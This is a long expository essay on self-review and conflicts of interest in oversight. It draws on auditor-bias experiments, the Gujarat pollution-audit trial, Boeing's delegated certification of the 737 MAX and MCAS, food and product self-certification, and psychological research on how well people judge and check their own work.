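Experiments avoid part of this problem, because researchers can give everyone the same facts. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which volunteers read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, as one would expect from people trying to please a client.

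The researchers then asked the volunteers who had played auditors to privately estimate the company's true value, and promised to reward them for coming close to the judgment of impartial experts. Slanting the answer could now only cost them money. The sellers' auditors still gave figures about 30% higher on average, so they seem to have believed their own slanted valuations. Some may simply have been reluctant to abandon a number they had already given, but that reluctance would be just as worrying in an auditor reviewing her own earlier valuation.

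The same article reports a study of 139 auditors from a large accounting firm, who judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that they had been hired by the company whose accounts were in question, and the others by a business dealing with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. The study doesn't show how far the first group's judgments were from impartial, because the second group wasn't neutral either and may have been too harsh.

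Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) extended this work in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* and again found that private judgments followed public ones. If the bias works this way, threatening to punish auditors for dishonesty will do little good, because the biased ones think they are being honest. Changing who hires auditors would be more useful.

The experiments were short and nobody's career depended on the answers, so they probably understate the influence of a client worth a million dollars a week. But they also leave out the lawsuits, colleagues and regulators that restrain a real auditor.

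### The trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside firm measure their pollution each year and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. In a randomized trial described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change who hired the auditors for about half of 473 plants.

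At those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other technicians revisited a random selection of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system. The researchers took their own measurements in both groups, so they knew roughly what an honest auditor should have found.

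Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also began to pollute less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Because the researchers chose the plants at random, it is safe to conclude that the package of changes caused the improvement. The trial also gives good reason to think that the auditors could measure pollution correctly all along. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, a difference that ignorance or poor equipment can't explain.

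It is much less clear which change made the auditors honest. It may have been that plants could no longer fire them, or that someone might repeat their measurements the following week. The bonus started a year after the other changes, which gives a hint of its effect, but random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to let some plants keep choosing their auditors while technicians rechecked the readings, and assign auditors to other plants without rechecking.

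The distinction matters for financial audits because a second technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can directly measure a patent's value. If the rechecking produced most of the benefit, little of it would carry over to financial audits. The trial also tested only the effect of having a stake. These auditors had not built the plants or advised on their filters, so the results don't show whether auditors who had would have done worse.

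### Knowledge of the client

The main objection to the bans is that an auditor who works closely with a company understands it better. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, told U.S. Senate investigators that the company benefited significantly from having Andersen involved every day and helping to design its most complex transactions from the start. The argument generally has some merit, because an auditor who didn't help design a deal has to spend weeks learning what its designer already knows. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors also had a lower rate of corrections, which is consistent with useful knowledge passing from one job to the other.

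Enron doesn't support the objection well, because Andersen had extensive knowledge and investors got no benefit from it. An auditor can also learn about a transaction without designing it. Under the SEC rules, an audit firm may use its own valuation specialists to examine a valuation that the client or another firm produced, and the SEC thought this might improve the audit. The client then has to pay two sets of experts, but the audit firm can still use its expertise and is barred only from producing the valuation itself.

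A more serious problem is that a company may have no other auditor to choose, which makes a bad one hard to replace. Only a few firms can audit a large multinational, and the company may already be buying services from several of them that auditors can't sell to companies they audit. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that directors of one company told the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, that the rules left them no choice of auditor.

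### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Hohl is reviewing the American rules, partly because private equity firms are buying into accounting firms and both auditors and their clients are adopting AI. He denies that the SEC wants to weaken the rules. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), he plans to update the SEC's guidance, then work with the PCAOB to bring its rules into line, and possibly revise the SEC's own rules, with no proposal before 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the PCAOB doesn't need its own independence rules.

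The international code has added rules instead. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), which reproduces it, lists new sections on tax planning that took effect in July 2025. Rules on using outside experts and on checking companies' sustainability reports take effect on 15 December 2026. In Britain, the audit regulator warned firms in November not to sell clients additional services by exaggerating their use of AI (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

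In 2024 the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, decided that the largest audit firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, which firms otherwise assess themselves. The board later proposed dropping that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* that the board voted in September to ease the standard.

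The SEC's own proposal would affect far more companies. Large public companies must currently have an outside auditor test the controls that protect their accounts against error and fraud, and managers have long complained about the cost. King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the main size threshold for this requirement from $700 million to $2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reports that most listed companies would be exempt. Exempt companies would still have to tell investors how well their controls work, but investors would have to rely on the company's own assessment.

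## Manufacturers that certify their own products: the 737 MAX and consumer goods

Unlike auditors, who work for a different firm from the one they audit, Boeing employees approve much of their own company's work on the government's behalf. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate approvals in this way, and most other countries' aviation regulators do something similar. The practice came under heavy scrutiny after two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

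### Who signs for the government

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, a unit inside the manufacturer can do much of the work required for the type certificate and can issue the airworthiness certificates itself.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers to act for it. Under the ODA program, which dates from 2005, it could authorize a whole company instead, and the company then chose the engineers for its ODA unit. These engineers can accept certification plans, which describe how the company will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules, and they can sign findings that it does. The FAA decides which rules apply to the design, issues the type certificate and audits the unit. It can also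 choose to make any finding itself.

JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing's unit, and delegated more as the work went on. About 1,500 people worked in that unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and had to cover five Boeing aircraft programs and make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

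### How MCAS got through

The MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger and sit in a different place than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. MCAS is software that can push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. The original version relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

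In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. In March 2019 the same kind of failure set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of what Boeing's reviewers knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, often in prosecutorial language, but they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and agree with the international team on the main technical facts.

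In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". At least four of Boeing's reviewers knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, if they emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the reviewers who were supposed to represent the FAA agreed with this approach.

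The FAA originally kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but it later delegated them to Boeing and so gave up its best chance to learn about the system for itself. Some FAA staff received briefings on MCAS, but the JATR team found that Boeing had scattered its description of the system across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Even someone who read everything Boeing submitted would not have learned which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

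In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more dangerous. It had designed the system for certain high-speed maneuvers, but flight tests showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabilizer further. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

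Boeing did not update its safety assessment for the new version, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The MAX's chief project engineer, one of the managers who approved the redesign, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Some people at Boeing questioned the safety of MCAS before the crashes. In 2015 a reviewer asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, Boeing's test pilots discounted a reviewer's concerns about faulty sensor readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened on both flights that crashed. These exchanges stayed inside the company, and the FAA certified the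 aircraft in March 2017.

### Pressure, and assumptions that everyone shared

Boeing had strong reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million.

The reviewers would not have paid that bill, but they worked for people who cared about it. In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the reviewers who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures don't show how often pressure changed a verdict. Boeing's procedures also discouraged reviewers from going to the FAA. According to the JATR team, reviewers who had a difficulty had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. They could contact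 the FAA's engineers only to clarify a technical method the FAA had already documented, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

The handling of a cockpit alert suggests how this affected the reviewers' role. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors gave different readings, but in August 2017 Boeing realized that it did not work on most of the MAX fleet. A reviewer agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The law did not require the alert for safety, but the alert was part of the design that the FAA had approved, and the reviewer was supposed to notice departures from that design.

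Moving these people onto the government's payroll would have removed only some of the pressure. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report safety issues.

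Pressure does not explain everything. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. This number came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allowed one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. In ten seconds, MCAS could move the stabilizer more than twice as far.

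The JATR team found no study that supported allowing pilots four seconds to respond. The three-second part of that figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, who don't expect one. In tests by NASA researchers, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allowed, even to faults they expected.

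Boeing and the FAA seem to have shared a blind spot. An honest FAA engineer with no connection to Boeing would probably have accepted the four-second figure because it came from her own agency. She would probably also have accepted Boeing's belief that repeated activations were no worse than one, which assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that the crew would correct the aircraft's trim each time. The FAA's rules for updated aircraft also left a gap, because they focused on the parts that a change affected. The angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so nobody had to examine what they might do in combination with MCAS.

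But the simulator test complicates this explanation, because from 2012 some people at Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. As at Arthur Andersen, outsiders lacked some of the information they needed because insiders hadn't passed it on. The international team believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, it would probably have demanded design changes. Boeing was using the stabilizer in a way that the regulations did not address, and a formal analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls. The team had the benefit of hindsight, but its judgment is plausible, because a reviewer who shared the mistaken belief about reaction times could still have objected to a system that relied on one sensor.

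### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people an airliner manufacturer chooses for its unit. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who interfere with reviewers face fines. The FAA may not delegate findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will behave. This check addresses the reaction-time problem directly, but it will help only if the FAA has better evidence than it had for the four-second reaction time.

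The reviewers still depended on Boeing after the law passed. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish a reviewer through her pay or her place in the ranking for furloughs.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality. In September 2025 it returned part of this authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). It returned the rest in July 2026, after finding "comparable" production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months (FAA, 2026).

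The alternating weeks were a rough experiment in self-review. If Boeing's reviewers had been more lenient than the government's inspectors, they should have found fewer faults. The result is encouraging, but the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's reviewers knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own. The result also applies only to the final inspection of finished aircraft, where a reviewer can compare the aircraft with an approved design. It is little evidence of how Boeing would judge a new system like MCAS.

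Government inspectors miss things too. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA had passed this aircraft itself, since it was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate at the time. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where a final inspection was unlikely to reveal that they were missing. This supports one of the FAA's reasons for returning the certification work to Boeing, that its inspectors can do more good by watching the aircraft being built.

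After the panel accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency has since raised the limit to 47. There will therefore be more aircraft to oversee.

The FAA has been slower to give up control over designs. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Certification took almost a decade. Boeing had to make design changes during that time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the closer review.

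### Food ingredients

American food companies have more freedom than Boeing to certify their own products. Since 1958 a new food additive has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless qualified experts generally recognize it as safe. Congress meant the exception for ingredients like salt and vinegar, but a company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and it does not have to tell the FDA. If it does notify the agency and the agency raises doubts, the company can withdraw the notice and still sell the ingredient, though the FDA may later act against it.

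In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined who makes these decisions, using 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety finding in 22% of cases, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made it in 13%. In another 64%, the finding came from an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant. None of the findings came from an independently chosen panel.

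The study measured conflicts of interest, so it can't show how many of the ingredients were unsafe. It also covered only the findings that companies chose to disclose. The undisclosed ones may well be worse, since a company with weak evidence has less reason to send it to a regulator.

In 2022, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish sold by Daily Harvest. The company blamed one ingredient, tara flour, which nobody outside the industry had assessed before people ate it. The FDA never confirmed that the flour was the cause, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not meet the standard for being "generally recognized as safe" and was an unapproved additive.

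Trans fats are a better example of a shared blind spot. For decades, food companies and most scientists treated partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of these fats, as safe. The FDA had formally accepted a few of these oils. In 2015, after research had linked trans fats to heart disease, the agency stopped letting companies rely on the oils being "generally recognized as safe". Mandatory review in the 1960s would probably not have kept trans fats out of food.

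In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to make these findings in private. The agency then put a proposal for mandatory notices on its agenda. This would let the FDA see every finding, a large improvement on not knowing that an ingredient exists. But a company could still choose the experts who made the finding, and the FDA would need enough staff to read the extra notices critically.

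### Cars in America and Europe

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no regulator approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers and tests them. The agency can order a recall if a model fails, or if the agency finds a dangerous defect that the standards don't cover.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve each new type of car. The authority relies on tests by specialist laboratories, which the manufacturer often chooses and pays. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type.

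In a 2015 study for the car industry, Carol Flannagan and colleagues found that cars built to European standards protected people better in front and side collisions, while cars built to American standards protected them better in rollovers. If advance approval made a large difference to safety, European cars should be clearly better in a crash. But the mixed results probably reflect what each set of standards requires, and reveal little about the effect of who does the certifying. Comparing total road deaths would be even less informative, since Americans drive more, and in larger vehicles.

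Some failures got past both systems. The Japanese company Takata falsified test data on airbag inflators that carmakers installed in cars on both continents. Some of the inflators later exploded and killed people. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Emissions are an exception to American self-certification because the Environmental Protection Agency must approve each model in advance, so Volkswagen deceived outside reviewers in both places. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring pollution from cars on ordinary roads, which neither approval process had required.

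The EU responded in 2018 by adding more of the checks and penalties used in the US. National authorities must now test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### Toasters and breast implants

For ordinary goods, the EU relies heavily on self-certification. A company that makes toasters assesses them against the safety rules, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration that they comply and attaches the CE mark. No outsider needs to look at a toaster before it reaches the shops. For riskier products, such as gas boilers and most medical devices, the manufacturer must hire an approved outside organization, known as a notified body. (The EU uses a similar division in its rules for AI systems.)

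Inspections find many self-declared products that break the rules. In 2017 the Commission reported that 32% of the toys and 58% of the electronics that national authorities had inspected did not comply. Inspectors look for suspicious products, and the figures include missing consumer information as well as real dangers. The figures still show that a CE mark is weak evidence of compliance, but not that outside approval would be much better, because nobody inspected a comparable group of externally approved goods.

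Outside approval can also fail badly. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to several hundred thousand women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence, and the fraud continued until French officials made an unannounced visit in 2010. TÜV Rheinland was independent in the sense that it had no part in making the implants. The main weakness was that it examined what PIP chose to show it.

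### Is delegation worth the risk?

The strongest argument for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The JATR team criticized Boeing and the FAA but did not oppose delegation, concluding that it gives regulators access to expertise and does not in itself compromise safety if regulators stay sufficiently involved. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 people with civil servants would be expensive, and many of the best candidates would be the engineers who already do the work.

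Aviation's safety record also counts in favor of delegation. In the years before the review, there was about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and in the United States only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. Regulators delegated much of their work throughout that period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying. The record can't show whether closer government review would have made flying safer still or prevented the two MAX crashes.

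Another argument is that manufacturers will be careful because mistakes can cost them a lot of money. This threat works best when harm is quick and easy to trace. Investigators can trace a toaster fire to the toaster's maker, but a person who develops heart disease after thirty years of eating trans fats can't identify the company responsible. Even when the cause is clear, the threat may not work in time. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the MAX, far more than it would have owed Southwest for simulator training. The risk of such losses did not make its managers cautious in 2013 or 2016, perhaps because they did not believe that the aircraft would crash.

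Delegation therefore seems easiest to defend for the final inspection of an aircraft, because the FAA can repeat the inspection and compare the results. It is much harder to defend for a new flight-control system or food ingredient, where the regulator may not know what to check unless the manufacturer tells it.

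## How well people judge and check their own work

Rules against self-review assume that people judge their own work less accurately than someone else would. We can't tell from the Enron and Boeing cases how true that is, because money, pressure and withheld information also played a part. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested the assumption more directly, often with tasks where the researchers know the right answer and participants have little or nothing to gain from judging wrongly.

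Researchers have studied two different abilities, rating your own skill and finding the errors in a particular piece of your own work. A bad speller may know that he can't spell and still be unable to find the misspelled words in his letter. Self-review depends mainly on finding errors, but there is much more research on rating skill.

### Rating your own skill

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or other people's evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means self-ratings don't predict performance at all and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by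 chance.

The correlation between people's self-ratings and their performance was 0.63 for language skills but only 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether he is lying. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains the difference. People who mispronounce a word tend to find out, but they rarely learn whether a stranger was lying to them. Doing the task first helped little. The correlation was 0.29 when people rated themselves afterward and 0.27 beforehand, although each figure rests on only four meta-analyses.

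Doctors are no better than other people at judging their own competence. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, found 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In one study, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence at injecting a knee joint and then injected an artificial knee, and the more confident ones did slightly worse. In another, British family doctors with extra training in caring for dying children listed what they still needed to learn. They named gaps in their medical knowledge but missed 8 of the 11 most important needs that researchers found in their diaries. The needs they missed concerned matters like ethics and communication.

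Many of these studies were small and used untested questionnaires, and only one reported that the outside assessors didn't know the doctors' self-ratings. A low correlation also doesn't show that people overrate themselves. If every doctor overrated herself by exactly ten points, the correlation would be perfect. If half guessed far too high and half far too low, it could be close to zero even though the average guess was right. Correlations therefore can't detect overrating, which is the more dangerous mistake when deciding who may certify her own work.

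*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023), a more recent review, gives a plausible reason why self-ratings are so weakly related to skill. People can't directly inspect the quality of their own knowledge, so they infer it from cues such as how easy something feels. These cues are often reasonably accurate, but they mislead people in systematic ways.

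### Are the unskilled unaware?

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell students on grammar, logic and humor and asked them to guess how they ranked. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. The top quarter ranked themselves somewhat too low.

Kruger and Dunning argued that you need the same knowledge to recognize an ungrammatical sentence as to write a grammatical one, so people who lack it make mistakes and then can't see them. If that is right, the people who make the most mistakes are also the worst at reviewing their own work.

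But much of this pattern would appear even if good and bad students had equally little insight. Suppose every student guesses that she is at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overestimate by 48 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate by 28. Luck adds to the effect, because the bottom quarter on any one test includes some decent students who had a bad day. Krueger and Mueller made this kind of objection in 2002. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) analyzed intelligence scores from 929 people using statistical methods that avoid this artifact, and found hardly any sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately.

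Two papers defend the original claim. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, corrected for luck in test scores, which shrank the pattern but did not remove it. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with far more people. Their results best fit a model in which poor performers are worse at telling whether a particular answer they gave is right.

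So the famous pattern exaggerates the problem, but the narrower claim, which is the one that matters for self-review, has decent support for grammar and logic. It probably doesn't extend to every skill, since most people can see that a soufflé has collapsed even if they can't bake one.

### Finding your own errors

Writers often complain that they can't proofread their own work. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, tested this by having students write a text and then look for errors in their own text or someone else's. The students found it harder to spot errors in what they had just written. Waiting two weeks reduced the difficulty.

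Writers may miss their own typos because they know what they meant to write and read that instead of what is on the page. This is a likelier explanation than having a stake in the work, because nobody gains anything by leaving a typo in place. After two weeks, a writer remembers less of what she meant to write and has to read the words. Her spelling and grammar are presumably no better by then, so she will still miss any errors that come from not knowing the rules.

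Radiologists read so many scans that they can reread an old one with little memory of it, which makes it easier to separate their lapses of attention from gaps in their knowledge. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read the same 65 chest CT scans twice, looking for abnormal lung changes. Each contradicted their own first reading in 11 to 21 cases. Hani Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) asked three experienced specialists to reread abdominal scans without seeing the original reports, some of which they had written. The new reports differed in major ways from the old ones in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and the specialists disagreed with themselves about as often as with one another.

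Because a radiologist's readings vary this much, reviewing her own work may catch some mistakes she missed the first time. If her errors all came from her training, she would repeat them each time. A second look may also introduce new mistakes, because a disagreement between the two readings doesn't show which one was correct.

Reviewers also miss things they can see once someone tells them what to look for. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a 1993 study of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had not raised concern. Radiologists who reread those mammograms found signs of cancer in 41% of them when they did not know about the later diagnosis, and in 75% when they did. People investigating a missed error already know about it, so they may overestimate how easy it was to catch.

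### What a second reader adds

A second radiologist looks at the images anew but has much the same training as the first. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes a Dutch experiment from 2001 in which radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. A single reader found 33% of the cancers. Two readers working independently found 46%, but two looking at the images together found only 37%, perhaps because one tended to go along with the other.

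The independent readers still found fewer cancers than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. One reader misses 67% of cancers, so two readers with unrelated errors would both miss 67% of 67%, or about 45%. They would find the other 55%, if a cancer counts as found when either reader reports it. The pairs actually found 46%, which suggests correlated errors, meaning errors that two judges make together more often than they would by chance. Some tumors are presumably hard for any trained radiologist to see.

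Adding an independent second reader also raised the share of healthy patients wrongly reported to have cancer from 8% to 13%. The benefits of double reading vary widely between studies, and in one study of barium enemas it produced more false alarms without finding any more disease. In an older experiment, eight radiologists read chest X-rays independently, and the best of several ways of combining their readings cut errors by 37% while adding 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

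### Your own argument in a stranger's name

How people review their own reasoning is harder to study, because they usually recognize an argument they have just made. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to avoid this problem.

In one study, 237 Americans recruited online answered five short logic problems. In a problem of this type, they might be told that a shop sells apples among other fruit and that none of the apples are organic, and then be asked what follows about the shop's fruit. It follows that some of the fruit isn't organic, but nothing follows about the fruit other than apples. Participants chose one of five answers and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and argument presented as another participant's, and could change their minds.

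On one problem the reminder was false. The researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as the stranger's, and told her that she had given a different answer. This substitute was the right answer if hers had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if hers had been right.

About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the switch, although only a third of those could pick out the problem. The researchers focused on the others, who had judged their own argument a few minutes after writing it, believing it was someone else's. They rejected 56% of these arguments, including 42 of the 64 for wrong answers (66%) and 18 of the 44 for right answers (41%). Although some people abandoned a correct answer, the number with the right answer rose from 44 to 68 out of 108.

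A second experiment, with 174 people, measured how critical they were while writing their arguments. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. Few did, and the share who changed their answer was only slightly higher among those who had been wrong (17%) than among those who had been right (13%). After the switch, participants who hadn't noticed it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

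Many people accepted a bad argument when it was their own, then saw within minutes that something was wrong with the same words. They had the ability to see the problem but had not used it on their own work, so this failure is different from a shared blind spot. Pay doesn't explain why they accepted the argument at first, because everyone received the same 70 cents.

However, the switch changed two things. The participant thought that a stranger had written the argument and that she had given a different answer, so the argument now contradicted her. Trouche and colleagues attribute the result mostly to the contradiction. They think people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and superficially when they agree, whoever wrote it. *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* supports this view. It found that people's prior beliefs affect their opinion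 of an argument more than the argument's quality does. A later study also found that people prefer arguments that fit their beliefs.

If disagreement is what makes reviewers critical, a reviewer who had no part in the work but likes its conclusion may be almost as lenient as the author. Researchers could test this by telling people that their own argument came from a stranger, without misreporting the answer they originally gave.

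Another reason for caution is that participants who had been wrong saw the right answer on the screen, credited to them, and some may have recognized it as better without finding any fault in their own argument. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also points out that the people who noticed the switch tended to be good at the problems, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people who mindlessly kept whatever answer the screen gave them would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often.

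### The bias blind spot

People see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, a tendency that psychologists call the bias blind spot. A reviewer who is going easy on herself may therefore not realize that she needs to compensate. In the original studies, reported in *The bias blind spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less susceptible to various biases than the average American and than their own classmates. In one study, participants explained their own test results in a self-serving way, but called a peer's similar explanation biased and their own unbiased.

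A preregistered replication, *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), found the same effect in experiments with 969 people. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. Unlike the original study, it also found that people thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, though that gap was only about a third as big. Vanity may therefore explain part of the blind spot, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

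A common explanation is that people use different evidence to judge themselves than to judge others. They judge whether a colleague is biased by what she does, but they check themselves for bias by searching their own thoughts for a wish to favor one side. That search can't reveal a bias that works unconsciously. The volunteer auditors who kept to their slanted valuations even when they were paid for accuracy probably found no such wish in themselves.

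These findings support Justice Kennedy's point in Caperton that judges can misread their own motives. They don't show that any particular person is wrong to consider herself fair, since some people are less biased than average.

### What helps

Paying people to judge themselves accurately doesn't seem to help much. Ehrlinger and colleagues offered poor performers money for accurate estimates of their own scores, but the performers still guessed far too high. This makes sense if most of these failures don't come from having a stake in the result. The proofreaders, the radiologists and the people given the logic problems made mistakes even though they had nothing obvious to gain from a wrong verdict. The self-ratings and the bias blind spot are less clear cases, because it is pleasant to think well of yourself.

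Delay helps people improve factual estimates as well as catch typos. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people to estimate facts and then to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess provided about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later provided about a third. A preregistered replication in 2014 confirmed that averaging helps. Waiting therefore gives a person some of the independence of a second reviewer, though for this kind of question asking someone else still helps more.

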